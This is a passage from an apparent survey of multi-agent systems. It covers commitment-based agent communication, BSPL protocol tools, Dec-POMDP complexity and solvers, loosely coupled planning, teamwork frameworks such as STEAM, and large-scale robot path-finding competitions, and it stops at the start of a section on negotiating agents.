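In *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language*, Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues (2006) propose a compromise that keeps FIPA's acts but defines them by attitudes that agents have expressed publicly. Once A has informed B that the road is flooded, A is on record as holding that view, whatever its program contains. An observer can object if A later tells someone else that the road is dry.

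### Promises on the record

Singh and others went further and defined messages by the promises they create. In the version that Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, use, a *social commitment* has four parts. A *debtor* promises a *creditor* to bring about a result if a condition is met. B's promise could be:

C(B, A, A delivers B's eastern parcel by noon, B delivers A's western parcel by 6 p.m.)

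The debtor comes first, then the creditor, the condition and the promised result. Agents can do the following with it:

| Operation | At the depot |
|---|---|
| Create | B sends A the offer |
| Detach | A delivers the eastern parcel at 11 a.m., so B now owes the western delivery unconditionally |
| Discharge | B delivers the western parcel at 4 p.m., which ends the commitment |
| Cancel | B withdraws its promise |
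| Release | A lets B off, for example because the customer has collected the parcel |

If B discharges the commitment, each van has driven 8 km. If B has neither delivered the parcel nor obtained a release by 6 p.m., B is in breach. Anyone who has the offer and the customers' receipts can see this without knowing what B believed or intended. The designers still have to decide when B may cancel. They could let B withdraw freely until A sets off with the parcel, and treat any later cancellation as a breach.

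The promise binds only B. If A leaves the eastern parcel in its van until the afternoon, B's promise lapses and A has broken no commitment. If B wants A to be bound too, the protocol can define A's acceptance as a commitment to deliver the eastern parcel. In a sale, likewise, the seller's offer creates one commitment and the buyer's acceptance creates another.

Designers can adopt these meanings without replacing the message format. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) define a library of acts by their effects on commitments and keep its syntax compatible with FIPA's. The nine contributors to the 2013 article disagree about much else, but all accept that definitions for open systems must rest on social concepts instead of mental ones, and that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable for such systems. Several of them had developed the alternative, so their agreement is not surprising. They agree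 less on whether commitments are enough. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis suggest that protocols for negotiation, argument or voting may also have to represent powers and entitlements. For example, saying "the auction is open" has no effect unless the speaker has the power to open it.

Two agents can also disagree about whether a commitment still holds when messages between them are slow. Suppose A delivers the eastern parcel at 11:50 but its report doesn't reach B until 12:10. At noon, B concludes that its own promise has lapsed, while A concludes that B owes it a delivery. Amit Chopra describes the same problem between a customer and a merchant. A and B could avoid it by using the time on the customer's receipt and having B allow time for late reports before it treats its promise as lapsed.

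### Protocols without a fixed order

Crossed messages also cause trouble for any protocol that consists of a fixed sequence. If the rules require A to report before B does, B may have to sit and wait for no good reason. Singh's BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, specifies what information each message needs and leaves the order open. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, explain it with a purchase that takes three messages. The same protocol, with the names changed to fit the depot, is:

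| Message | From and to | Information the sender must have | Information the message adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | B to A | None | Deal number, parcels |
| East delivered | A to B | Deal number, parcels | Eastern receipt |
| West delivered | B to A | Deal number, parcels | Western receipt |

An agent may send a message if it already has everything in the third column, from messages it has sent or received, and doesn't yet have a value for anything in the fourth. Once B has made the offer, it can therefore report its own delivery before or after it hears from A. If B's report arrives before the offer, A can still go ahead, because the report includes the deal number and the parcels. Receiving a message twice does no harm, since the second copy adds no information.

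The same rule can make two messages mutually exclusive. If "accept" and "reject" both add a value for "decision", an agent that has sent one can't send the other, because "decision" already has a value.

A program called Tango checks such protocols for two properties. A protocol is *safe* if no run of it can give the same item two different values, and *live* if every run can continue to completion. In the three-message protocol, the agents can send and receive the messages in 12 orders. Tango needs to check only one of them and finishes in about a thousandth of a second.

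Suppose the designer mistakenly makes A's report add the western receipt, as B's does, instead of the eastern one. The protocol is then unsafe, because A and B could report at the same moment and create two conflicting western receipts. It also isn't live, because no message ever adds the eastern receipt. Chopra and colleagues planted the equivalent mistake in their purchase protocol, and Tango found both faults and listed the steps that lead to each. With only three messages, a careful designer could have found them too, but the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the size of the protocol, so the savings matter more for larger protocols.

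The other tools help programmers build agents that follow a checked protocol. Kiko sits between the network and the part of the agent that makes decisions. It keeps a set of partly completed forms, one for each message the agent could legally send, and the programmer writes only the code that chooses which forms to complete. Kiko checks the completed forms before sending them, so the agent can't violate the message rules. The agent can still break a promise, such as B's promise to drive west, because software of this kind can't make it carry out the promised action.

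Mandrake handles expected messages that don't arrive. If B hears nothing from A, either the report got lost or A never sent it, and a more reliable network would help only in the first case. With Mandrake, a programmer can write a policy such as "send a reminder every day until the reply arrives, up to five times". Another tool, Cupid, translates commitments into database queries. A query for breaches searches the stored messages for deals with an eastern receipt from before noon and no western receipt by six.

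Chopra and colleagues rate their tools for exchanging messages, Tango, Kiko and Mandrake, as stable. The tools for tracking commitments are less mature. Cupid is in beta, and Azorus, which combines commitments with these protocols inside an agent's own reasoning, is in alpha. They acknowledge that the field can't yet explain how to build such systems on a very large scale. They also criticise current frameworks for language-model agents for arranging the agents' work as a fixed graph of tasks, which leaves little room to respond to exceptions. They infer this from decades of experience with older workflow software, and their own examples don't test it on language models.

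### Why keep a promise?

With a sound protocol and a shared vocabulary, A and B will agree on what B promised, and with receipts they can establish whether B did it, but the deal may still be a bad one. B could offer to take A's western parcel only if A delivers the eastern one and washes B's van. A might accept because it would still save 6 km, and the commitment would be as clear and easy to check as the one for the even swap.

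The record also gives B no reason to comply. Keeping the promise normally requires no extra driving, but suppose B's own western customer cancels at 11:30, after A has delivered the eastern parcel. B would then have to drive 6 km for A's benefit alone, and could avoid the trip by staying at the depot.

In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Frank Dignum objects that the link between an agent's commitments and its behaviour is not well defined. He suggests that an institution could regulate agents according to their commitments, but the agents would have to know about it and accept it. Jamal Bentahar wants researchers to use game theory and mechanism design to build incentives into the protocols themselves. In B's case, a deposit worth more than 6 km of driving would be enough if a third party held it and accepted the customers' receipts as proof.

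## How hard it is to plan together

A deposit can make B keep its promise, but the agents still must decide which promises are worth making. In AI, *planning* means finding a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A planning program uses each action's conditions and effects. For example, loading a parcel requires the parcel and the van to be in the same place, and afterwards the parcel is in the van.

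With a second agent, the agents' actions can clash, as when both vans need the same ramp. One action can also help another, as when A leaves a parcel where B will pick it up. The agents may also see different things, so each may have to act without knowing what its partner has learned.

### Merging separate plans

In 1983 Michael Georgeff proposed a way to deal with clashes. Each agent plans as if it were alone, and a program then adds messages that make one agent wait for the other where necessary. Suppose the depot has one ramp and one trolley:

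- A's plan: take the ramp, take the trolley, load, return both, drive east.
- B's plan: take the trolley, take the ramp, load, return both, drive west.

The program could merge these plans as follows:

1. **Drop the harmless actions.** Loading and driving don't interfere with anything the other agent does. Without them, the number of possible orders for the two agents' actions falls from 252 to 20.
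2. **Compare the remaining actions in pairs.** The program marks combinations that can't occur, such as both agents having the ramp.
3. **Work backwards.** If A has the ramp and B has the trolley, neither can continue. The program marks this situation as unsafe too, although no two actions have clashed yet.
4. **Add messages.** Each agent now asks a supervising program for permission before it takes anything. The supervisor lets one agent start and makes the other wait until the ramp and trolley are back.

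Only two of the 20 orders are safe, one with A going first and one with B going first. Georgeff's analysis finds the danger without listing every order, which matters because the number grows exponentially with plan length. *An Implementation of a Multi-Agent Plan Synchronizer* (Stuart, 1985) describes a working program that adds such messages and still allows every safe order.

Merging plans prevents collisions and deadlocks, but it doesn't search for better plans. If A and B each plan to drive 14 km, each will still drive 14 km after merging. To find the swap that saves 12 km, a planner has to consider both agents' actions together.

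### Acting on different information

Suppose a heavy cabinet is equally likely to be at the eastern or the western address, and collecting it takes both vans. Each agent gets its own tip about the address, and each tip is right 80 per cent of the time. The agents can't contact each other after getting their tips. Collecting the cabinet scores 10, going together to the wrong address scores 0, and splitting up scores −10.

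If both agents follow their tips, they collect the cabinet 64 per cent of the time and split up 32 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.2. If they agree in advance to go east whatever they hear, they average 5, which is the best they can do without talking, even though they ignore their tips. If they could talk, they could both follow A's tip and average 8.

The standard model of such problems is the *Dec-POMDP*, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of:

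- a set of agents;
- a set S of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s becomes s′ when the agents take the combination of actions a;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives one number shared by all the agents;
- a set of observations Ωᵢ for each agent i;
- an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability that the agents make the combination of observations o after a has led to s′;
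- a starting state, or probabilities for several, and a number of steps h, called the horizon.

An agent's *policy* specifies what it will do after every possible sequence of its observations. The planner looks for the set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected sum of R(s, a) over the h steps. It can compute the policies centrally, but each agent must then follow its own policy using only its own observations.

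If each agent has two actions and two possible observations, a policy for three steps specifies one action for the first step, two for the second (one after each observation) and four for the third. These seven choices give 2⁷ = 128 policies. Over five steps there are 31 choices and 2³¹ policies, about 2.1 billion, so a pair of agents has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. A computer that could check every joint policy for four steps in one second would take about 136 years to check those for five.

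Better methods don't have to check every policy, but they can only help so much. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. (The date is that of an online edition. They presented the result in 2000 and published a fuller version in 2002.) NEXP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. It is proven that no polynomial-time method can solve every case of such a problem, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed. The best exact methods will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

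The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor with about a million rows and a million columns. There are a few kinds of tile, and rules about which ones may lie side by side. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, who then names a tile without knowing the other's square. The agents lose a point if they have the same square and name different tiles, if they have neighbouring squares and name tiles that don't fit together, or if either has the top left corner and names the wrong tile for it. To be sure never to lose a point, they must have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of all trillion squares. Yet the puzzle takes only about 80 steps, because the environment reveals the positions one binary digit at a time.

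If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only need to look in the rules for two tiles that suit those squares. With free, instant and reliable communication, agents can pool all their observations. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) explain in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* that the agents then need only one shared *belief*, a list of probabilities for the possible states, and one policy that turns beliefs into joint actions. The problem is the same as for a single agent controlling both vans.

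| Situation | Difficulty over a limited number of steps |
|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole state | Polynomial time |
| One agent sees part of the state, or a fixed number of agents share all their observations | PSPACE-complete: needs manageable memory, but probably not manageable time |
| Agents see different parts of the state and can't communicate | NEXP-complete |

Many real teams can communicate some of the time. Al-Husseini and colleagues' model covers cases in which the agents' actions affect when they can communicate. In one of their examples, aircraft and boats evacuate patients where communication is unreliable, and a pilot might choose a longer route to pass through an area with a signal.

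Problems can also be easier if the agents hardly affect each other. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete if each agent's actions and observations concern only its own part of the world, and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. The shared reward is then the only link between the agents. Giving the agents a goal state to reach doesn't by itself make the problem easier. With no limit on the number of steps, finding the best joint policy is undecidable. Even then, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that takes finite time to find a joint policy whose reward is within any chosen distance of the best.

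### Loosely coupled agents

Planning can remain manageable for a large team if its members rarely need each other. *From One to Many* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2008) showed this with *MA-STRIPS*, a model in which all the agents know the starting situation and their actions have predictable results. The model consists of facts that can be true or false, a separate set of actions for each agent, the facts that are true at the start and the facts the agents want to be true at the end.

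A fact is *private* to an agent if no other agent's actions require or change it, and an action is private if it involves only private facts. All other actions are *public*. Driving a van from one junction to the next is usually private, because no other agent's plan depends on where the van is. Unloading a parcel where another van can collect it is public. The *interaction graph* has a link from one agent to another if the first can create or destroy a condition that the second needs.

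Brafman and Domshlak's method searches for the public actions and leaves each agent to fill in the rest:

1. Allow each agent one public action.
2. Choose public actions for the agents and put them in order.
3. Check that earlier actions supply every public condition that a later one needs, and that nothing destroys it in between.
4. Have each agent check that it can carry out its public actions in that order by adding private ones.
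5. If no choice passes both checks, allow each agent one more public action and try again.

Suppose ten vans pass a parcel from district to district. Each van drives only in its own district, which has 100 junctions, and needs at most two public actions, loading at one handover point and unloading at the next. If a planner treats the vans as one system, there are 10²⁰ combinations of positions, and an eleventh van would multiply this by 100. With Brafman and Domshlak's method, each van only has to find a route among its own 100 junctions, and the planner checks that the parcel reaches each handover point before the next van loads it. An eleventh van adds one more small route problem and one more handover.

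They prove that the time the method needs is at most about

f(I) × exp(δ) + exp(δω),

leaving out factors that grow only polynomially. Here f(I) is the time a single agent needs to plan around its promised actions. The number δ is the most public actions that any one agent needs, in the plan that keeps this number lowest. The *tree-width* ω measures how tangled the links between agents are. It is 1 for a chain like the ten vans and close to the number of agents if everyone affects everyone else. The number of agents doesn't appear in either exponent. Two agents that have to exchange a parcel 50 times may therefore be harder to plan for than ten that hand it over once each.

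The way agents state their needs also affects how long planning takes. If van 4 asks for "a parcel from somebody", the planner has to consider all of van 4's possible suppliers together. If van 4 instead asks van 3 to bring the parcel by a certain point in the plan, the planner can check those two vans separately from the others. Naming the supplier and the deadline creates more possible requests to choose from, but Brafman and Domshlak show that it can still cut the worst-case time exponentially.

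Nissim and Brafman later adapted A*, a standard search method, to use the same structure. When the agents were loosely coupled, the parallel version's speedup was greater than the number of processors, because it also avoided repeating work on equivalent orders of independent actions. It solved test problems that no planner had solved before.

None of this helps if one agent's own planning problem is nearly as large as the whole team's. The guarantee also depends on predictable actions and complete information, so it doesn't apply to the cabinet.

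### What planning together gives away

Companies may want to coordinate their vans without revealing customers or routes. Brafman and Domshlak's method lets an agent keep its private actions to itself, since it only has to promise public ones. But in MA-STRIPS, whether an action is "private" depends on how it interacts with other agents' actions, not on what its owner wants to keep secret. A parcel's presence at a shared depot is a public fact even if A's owner would prefer to hide it.

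Agents can also deduce private facts from public messages. Suppose A won't tell B where its van is on a straight road, but will give the van's distance from any proposed meeting point. If A says the van is 5 km from the 0 km marker, the van could be on either side of that marker. If A then says the van is also 5 km from the 10 km marker, B knows that it is at 5 km.

Researchers call a planning method *weakly private* if agents never send their private facts. It is *strongly private* if other agents also can't deduce more from the messages than they could from the public facts and the finished plan. A method in which A sends its distances is only weakly private. A could instead say only whether it can reach a meeting point by noon, which would reveal less but make it harder to find the shortest plan. Cryptographic methods let agents compute a result without showing each other their data, but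 they need much more computation. Even then, B learns from the finished plan where and when to meet A.

### Plans that an agent would rather change

So far the agents have shared a goal. If they have different owners, the best joint plan may not be stable. Suppose vans A and B must cross a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes if one van uses it but 20 minutes each if both do, and the ring road takes 25. In the plan with the lowest total time, A takes the bridge and B takes the ring road, for a total of 35 minutes. But B would save 5 minutes by switching to the bridge, even though this would add 10 minutes to A's trip. Once both are using the bridge, neither can save time by switching, and their total is 40 minutes.

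One response from planning research is to look only for stable plans. In *best-response planning*, the agents start with a joint plan that works and take turns improving their own parts while the others' parts stay fixed. Each turn is an ordinary single-agent planning problem, which makes the method fast. If the agents affect each other only by crowding shared routes, as the vans do, the process always ends in a Nash equilibrium. Here it ends with both vans on the bridge, so requiring a stable plan adds 5 minutes.

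Another response is to change the incentives. If A compensates B for 7 minutes of driving to take the ring road, A's trip is equivalent to 17 minutes and B's to 18, both less than on the crowded bridge. Alternatively, the bridge's owner could charge each van for the delay it causes the other. B would then pay for 10 minutes on top of its own 20, so it would choose the ring road. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism also charges agents for the losses they cause others, but its guarantee that agents report honestly depends on finding the best joint plan.

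Agents can lie about their options as well as their parcels. In an early air-traffic program, the aircraft with the most alternatives changed course to avoid congestion, so a self-interested aircraft could claim to have none in order to stay on course. An agent can also hide a skill, such as the ability to lift heavy parcels, to avoid being given them.

### Finding good plans instead of the best ones

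Taking turns is also a common way to find approximate solutions for agents with a shared reward. The total reward never falls, but the process can stop before it reaches the best plan. In the cabinet example, suppose both agents start by following their tips, which is worth 3.2. If B alone switches to always going east, the average falls to −1, and B's other options are no better. Neither agent can improve the plan alone, so the search never finds the agreement worth 5. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the best joint plan for agents with a shared reward is always a Nash equilibrium, but that other equilibria can be worse.

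Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, reduce this problem by making the search optimistic at first. In their example, two agents get 2 if both choose *a*, 6 if both choose *b* and −10 if they choose differently. If each starts by choosing *a* 90 per cent of the time, improving their policies in turn leads both to settle on *a*. Their method first gives extra weight to high rewards, so the small chance of 6 outweighs the likely loss and both agents end up choosing *b*. It gradually removes this weight, so the final plan maximises the ordinary average reward. It also changes the policies in small steps to avoid ruling out options too soon.

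The method saves time by limiting each agent to a few memory states instead of a full record of its observations. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, including the number of memory states, but it guarantees only a plan that no agent can improve on its own. The table shows its average rewards on three standard tests over 100 steps.

| Test | No memory | Two memory states | Most memory tested |
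|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then choose a door | −123 | 120 | 152 (four states) |
| Two agents push boxes, some of which need both of them | 2,229 | 2,352 | 2,421 (four states) |
| Rovers visit sites on Mars to collect data | 253 | 252 | 254 (three states) |

Memory matters a great deal in the tiger problem, the smallest of the three, but hardly at all in the rover problem. Sinha and colleagues conclude that some of the largest standard tests are easier than their size suggests, and they call for tests that require agents to remember more.

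In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024), Peralez, Delage and colleagues aim for plans much closer to the best. Their planner chooses the agents' rules for each step one agent at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. This doesn't make the plans worse, because the planner takes the later choices into account when it makes the earlier ones. Choosing this way reduces the time for one basic calculation from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the planner's data. This doesn't contradict the NEXP result, because the data can grow exponentially.

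With one processor core and a one-hour limit, the planner found a ten-step plan for seven recycling robots. A version that chose all the robots' rules at once ran out of time on a two-step plan. On the tiger problem, the planner scored 171 over 100 steps, and Sinha and colleagues' method scored 152. On box pushing, however, the planner scored 2,366, which was less than their method scored with four memory states. A method that approaches the best plan if it runs long enough can therefore do worse than a simpler one when time is short.

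Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, also calculate an upper limit on the score any plan can get, because a plan's own score doesn't show how much better another plan could be. They find the limit by solving an easier version of the problem in which the agents see the true state from time to time. Extra information can't make the best plan worse, so no plan for the original problem can score above this limit.

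Other researchers focus on problems whose structure makes planning easier. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a planner for robots whose actions and observations are predictable, so most of the uncertainty is about the starting situation.

These methods mostly assume that somebody computes all the policies together. If A and B plan separately, they may choose different solutions even when both calculate correctly. Always going east and always going west are equally good ways to look for the cabinet, but the agents will split up if they choose differently. They may also start with different beliefs because they haven't shared all their data. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) presents a method that guarantees such agents choose the same joint actions. It also estimates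 how much reward they lose because of the missing data, which can help them decide when to communicate. In simulations of a search for fires, the method outperformed other planners that fix all the actions in advance, but it does not yet handle plans that respond to new observations.

The NEXP proof rules out a fast method that finds the best plan for every team. Zinovi Rabinovich, Claudia Goldman and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2003 that even finding a nearly best plan is intractable in general. These results concern the hardest cases, such as a floor puzzle that requires a trillion consistent answers, and a delivery team may never face anything similar. But success on a few small tests doesn't show that real problems are easy, especially since the planners know every probability in advance.

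Designers can also change the problem by setting fixed handover points so that agents rarely interact, building in a rule such as keeping right, or giving the agents a way to call each other.

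## Simulation tests of hand-built agent teams

Researchers have also built teams of agents and run them, because proofs about the hardest cases don't show how a team will do on ordinary ones. For about forty years they have done this mostly in simulators, where they can repeat the same situation with a different method of coordination.

### Sensing stations that share their plans

*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes one of the first such simulators, which modelled sensing stations that had to merge their maps of vehicle movements. Each station works out partial results, such as a short stretch of a vehicle's route, and sends them to other stations, which extend or correct them. Victor Lesser later acknowledged that agents working this way can easily become uncoordinated. For example, two stations may analyse the same stretch of road while a third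 waits for a result that no station has started on.

Lesser's group tried several remedies, including a fixed division of responsibilities. The most sophisticated was *partial global planning*, which Edmund Durfee and Lesser developed in the 1980s:

1. Each station makes its own plan and summarises it: what it is trying to find out, its main steps and when it expects to finish them.
2. It sends the summary to other stations.
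3. Each station combines the summaries it has received into a picture of what part of the team is doing. This is the partial global plan.
4. It looks for duplicated work, and for results that would help another station if they came sooner.
5. It changes its own plan accordingly, and sends an update if its plans change much.

Suppose one station has data on kilometres 0 to 6 of a road, another has data on kilometres 4 to 10, and each kilometre takes a minute to analyse. Without coordination, both stations analyse the overlap and finish after six minutes. If they exchange summaries, they can divide the road at kilometre 5 and finish after five minutes. The exchange saves time only if sending and comparing the summaries takes less than a minute.

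Durfee and Lesser found in their simulations that partial global planning generally led to faster solutions, but the stations had to spend time on messages and replanning. They could save some of this time by ignoring small delays and reporting only long ones. A station that does this sends fewer messages and its partners don't have to replan constantly, but they may be working from an outdated plan.

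### Telling partners that the job is off

A job that has become pointless is a bigger problem than a late result. Jennings's *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* describes applying GRATE, a general cooperation program, to two industrial problems. The agents cooperated usefully until something unexpected happened.

Jennings built GRATE*, whose agents have explicit *joint responsibility*. This extends joint intention, which requires agents to tell their partners when a goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. An agent in GRATE* must also tell its partners when the agreed plan has stopped working, even if the goal can still be achieved.

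The main test was on managing an electricity network. One agent collected alarms, another looked for the fault, and a third worked out which area had lost power. Jennings compared a team with joint responsibility, a team with individual intentions only, and a group of selfish agents. The team with joint responsibility did significantly better when the situation was complex and changing. For example, if the agent collecting alarms learns that they came from maintenance work, joint responsibility requires it to tell the other two. With individual intentions only, it can drop the job and leave them looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The size of the advantage depends on how often plans fail, which the designer decides in a simulation.

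Milind Tambe's STEAM made coordination rules reusable. Tambe had worked on simulated helicopter pilots whose designers wrote separate rules for each situation but missed some situations. In one run, a company of helicopters waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe replaced these rules with one general set and used it for attack helicopters, transport helicopters and simulated football players.

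STEAM organises large, partly finished plans using ideas from SharedPlans. Its rules requiring agents to communicate come from joint intentions, and they save agents from working out each time whether a report would help.

An agent that followed these duties literally would send far too many messages, so STEAM weighs each one. An agent should tell its team that a goal is finished or impossible if

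p × M > c,

where p is the probability that its teammates don't already know, M is the cost to the team if they act on different information, and c is the cost of the message. Suppose M is 10 and c is 1. When all the helicopters can see that they have reached the landing site, p might be 0.05. The expected loss from silence is then 0.5, so nobody needs to announce the arrival. If only the scout can see that the route is blocked, p might be 0.9 and the expected loss is 9, so the scout should report it. But if the enemy could locate the helicopters from a radio message, c might be 20, and the scout should stay silent.

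The same rules worked in three domains, which is better evidence that they are general than a high score in one domain would be. However, the designer still has to estimate p, M and c, and a poor estimate can leave the team waiting for a message that never arrives.

### Planning with and without pooled information

STEAM's agents followed team plans that people had written. *The International Competition of Distributed and Multiagent Planners (CoDMAP)* (Komenda, Stolba and Kovacs, 2016) describes a 2015 competition for programs that produce such plans themselves. The organisers wanted researchers to share a language for describing problems and a set of tests, and hoped to attract people from outside multi-agent research. The benchmark had 240 problems, 20 in each of 12 domains such as parcel delivery, lifts, taxis and planetary rovers.

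In the centralised track, a planner could use a description of the whole problem, a description divided among the agents, or both. In the distributed track, each agent's part of the planner ran on a separate machine, and the parts had to communicate over a network. Together they produced a separate list of actions for each agent.

The best centralised planners solved more problems than the best distributed ones. This suggests that pooling information helps, but the two tracks also used different planners and hardware, so the results don't show how much keeping information private reduces performance. Running on separate machines also doesn't guarantee privacy.

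### Two robots at a crossing

Warehouse robots need a more specialised kind of joint plan, in which every robot reaches its destination without hitting another. Finding such a plan is called *multi-agent path finding*. In the usual model, the robots move between neighbouring cells of a grid in equal time steps. Two robots collide if they enter the same cell at the same step or swap cells. Guni Sharon and colleagues' *conflict-based search* finds a plan with the shortest total travel time.

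Suppose robot A is just west of a crossing and must reach the cell just east of it. Robot B is just south of the crossing and must reach the cell just north of it. In each step, a robot can move one cell or wait.

1. **Plan for each robot alone.** Each needs two steps, for a total of four.
2. **Look for a collision.** Both robots would be on the crossing after the first step.
3. **Split the problem in two.** One branch bans A from the crossing at that moment, and the other bans B.
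4. **Replan only for the robot with the new ban.** In the first branch, A waits for one step and arrives after three, while B still takes two. The total is five. The second branch also has a total of five, with B waiting instead.
5. **Check the branch with the lowest total.** The two are tied, so the program can pick the first. A enters the crossing as B leaves it to the north, so they don't collide and the search is over.

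If there had been another collision, the program would have split that branch again. Splitting never loses a collision-free plan, because in any such plan at least one of the two robots is off the crossing after the first step. The program always checks the remaining branch with the lowest total, so the first collision-free plan it finds has the lowest total possible.

If a warehouse has 20 separate crossings like this one, the basic method has to examine more than a million branches before it can accept a plan, because it must first rule out every branch that might give a shorter plan. Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, note that optimal methods such as conflict-based search don't scale to hundreds of robots. Amazon's warehouses can have more than 4,000 robots.

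### Ten thousand robots, one second

The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, tests programs that control teams of up to 10,000 simulated robots. The robots receive new destinations as they reach old ones, and the program has one second to choose every robot's next move. Turning takes time, as it does for real robots. The goal is to reach as many destinations as possible.

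In *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe their winning entry from 2023. The program starts with a fast set of rules called *priority inheritance with backtracking* (PIBT). Robots choose their moves in order of priority. If robot A tries to enter a cell that robot B occupies, B temporarily inherits A's priority and has to move, if necessary by pushing robot C out of the way in turn. If C has nowhere to go, B tries another cell, and if B can't move at all, A has to choose differently. PIBT produced moves for 10,000 robots within a quarter of a second. The program used the rest of the time to look for better paths for small groups of robots.

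The competition scored each entry on ten tests by dividing its tasks per step by the best result anyone achieved. Jiang and colleagues scored 9.755 out of 10, ahead of the second team's 9.502. As far as they knew, the next two teams mainly used methods based on conflict-based search or on planning for each robot independently. So conflict-based search remained competitive at this scale, though not in the form that guarantees the best plan.

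On four of the tests, including those with 8,000 and 10,000 robots, the improved plans at first completed fewer tasks than PIBT alone. The program planned only 10 or 20 steps ahead, and paths that were shorter over that distance could lead more robots into the same jam. Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by making some routes count as longer than they were, which made the robots more likely to keep to certain directions. This works somewhat like Shoham and Tennenholtz's one-way roads, except that a robot can still go the other way. In three of the tests, they also got their best results by disabling some of the robots.

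A team from HSE University in Moscow won every category in the next edition, according to www1.ru's *Russian Scientists Win International Robotics Competition* (2025). Two of its members, Yukhnevich and Andreychuk, explain the main idea in *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025). PIBT assumes that B can leave its cell immediately, but B may have to turn first. Their version considers short sequences of actions rather than single ones, so A can plan to wait two steps while B turns round and then follow it. It also lets a robot reconsider its choice a limited number of times. Planning for 10,000 robots takes less than a tenth of a second. When they added the search for better paths and the adjusted route lengths, no rival did better overall on three of the competition's five maps.

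Eder and colleagues have since beaten the top two entries from 2024 on one of these maps, a 32-by-32 grid with only 819 free cells. An AI coding agent wrote their program under human direction in about 42 hours, for about $700. The program does not use a language model when it runs. The table gives the average number of tasks completed per step, calculated from their results.

| Robots | Better of the two 2024 entries | Coding agent's program |
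|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 2.03 | 2.26 |
| 400 | 2.98 | 3.31 |
| 700 | 2.61 | 2.79 |
| 800 | 1.58 | 2.13 |

The largest gain, 35 per cent, came with 800 robots, when only 19 cells were empty. The coding agent had an advantage because it started with code from earlier entrants, including the 2023 winner, and could concentrate on a single map. But competitors also tune their programs to particular maps, and the new program did about as well on another layout after retuning.

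In a second test, coding agents wrote a program to control 65 robots in a detailed simulation of a real warehouse. The robots completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 under the warehouse company's own carefully tuned system. The program allows a move only if all the robots can still get back to a set of safe positions. From there, any robot can reach any other position by shifting the rest around, as in a sliding puzzle. Eder and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, the robots never collide and every accepted task gets done unless someone withdraws or replaces it. They concede that the coding agents' programs are hard for people to check or modify.

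Until recently, the League's robots always moved exactly as instructed. Chen (2026) announced in *League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!* that robots would now sometimes be late because of simulated mechanical or communication problems. This makes the test more realistic, since one late robot can hold up all the robots behind it.

### Robots with one owner

*The League of Robot Runners* (Chan, Chen and colleagues) describes a simulator in which a single program chooses every robot's next move. The robots therefore don't have to persuade each other, and no robot can break a promise. The helicopters and the electricity agents did exchange messages, but their designers had given them a common goal and the same rules for cooperating. These tests are good evidence that coordination can work on a large scale, but they provide little evidence about agents that have reasons to mislead each other.

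Some of the methods would be easy to exploit. PIBT sets priorities by the robots' distances from their destinations, so a company could get its robots through a shared warehouse faster by reporting false destinations. STEAM's rule weighs the drawbacks of sending a message against the loss to the whole team if it isn't sent. A selfish agent would count only its own share of that loss, so it would stay silent more often.

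A high total can also hide losses for individual robots. The League's program may leave an awkward task waiting indefinitely if that lets it complete more of the others, which would matter a great deal to a customer waiting for that parcel. The table shows a similar conflict. On the small map, 400 robots complete more tasks per step than 800 do, so a single owner of all 800 would do better to switch some off. If two companies had 400 robots each, both might gain by withdrawing half of them, but each would prefer the other to do it.

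## Tournaments and controlled tests of negotiating agents

Two companies that share a warehouse would have to bargain over how many robots each withdraws, without knowing how much the other loses by withdrawing one. Their agents would need strategies that work against an opponent whose preferences they have to guess. Researchers have compared such strategies in an annual tournament since 2010, and they now test language models in similar ways.

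### The parts of a negotiator

A hand-written negotiating agent usually has a bidding strategy that chooses its offers, a model of what the opponent wants, and a rule for accepting offers.

Many bidding strategies go back to *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, in which Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings (1998) described several families of concession tactics. An agent with a *time-dependent* tactic concedes along a fixed curve. Leaving out a constant that adjusts the opening offer, its offer in round t is

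start + (limit − start) × (t/T)^(1/β).

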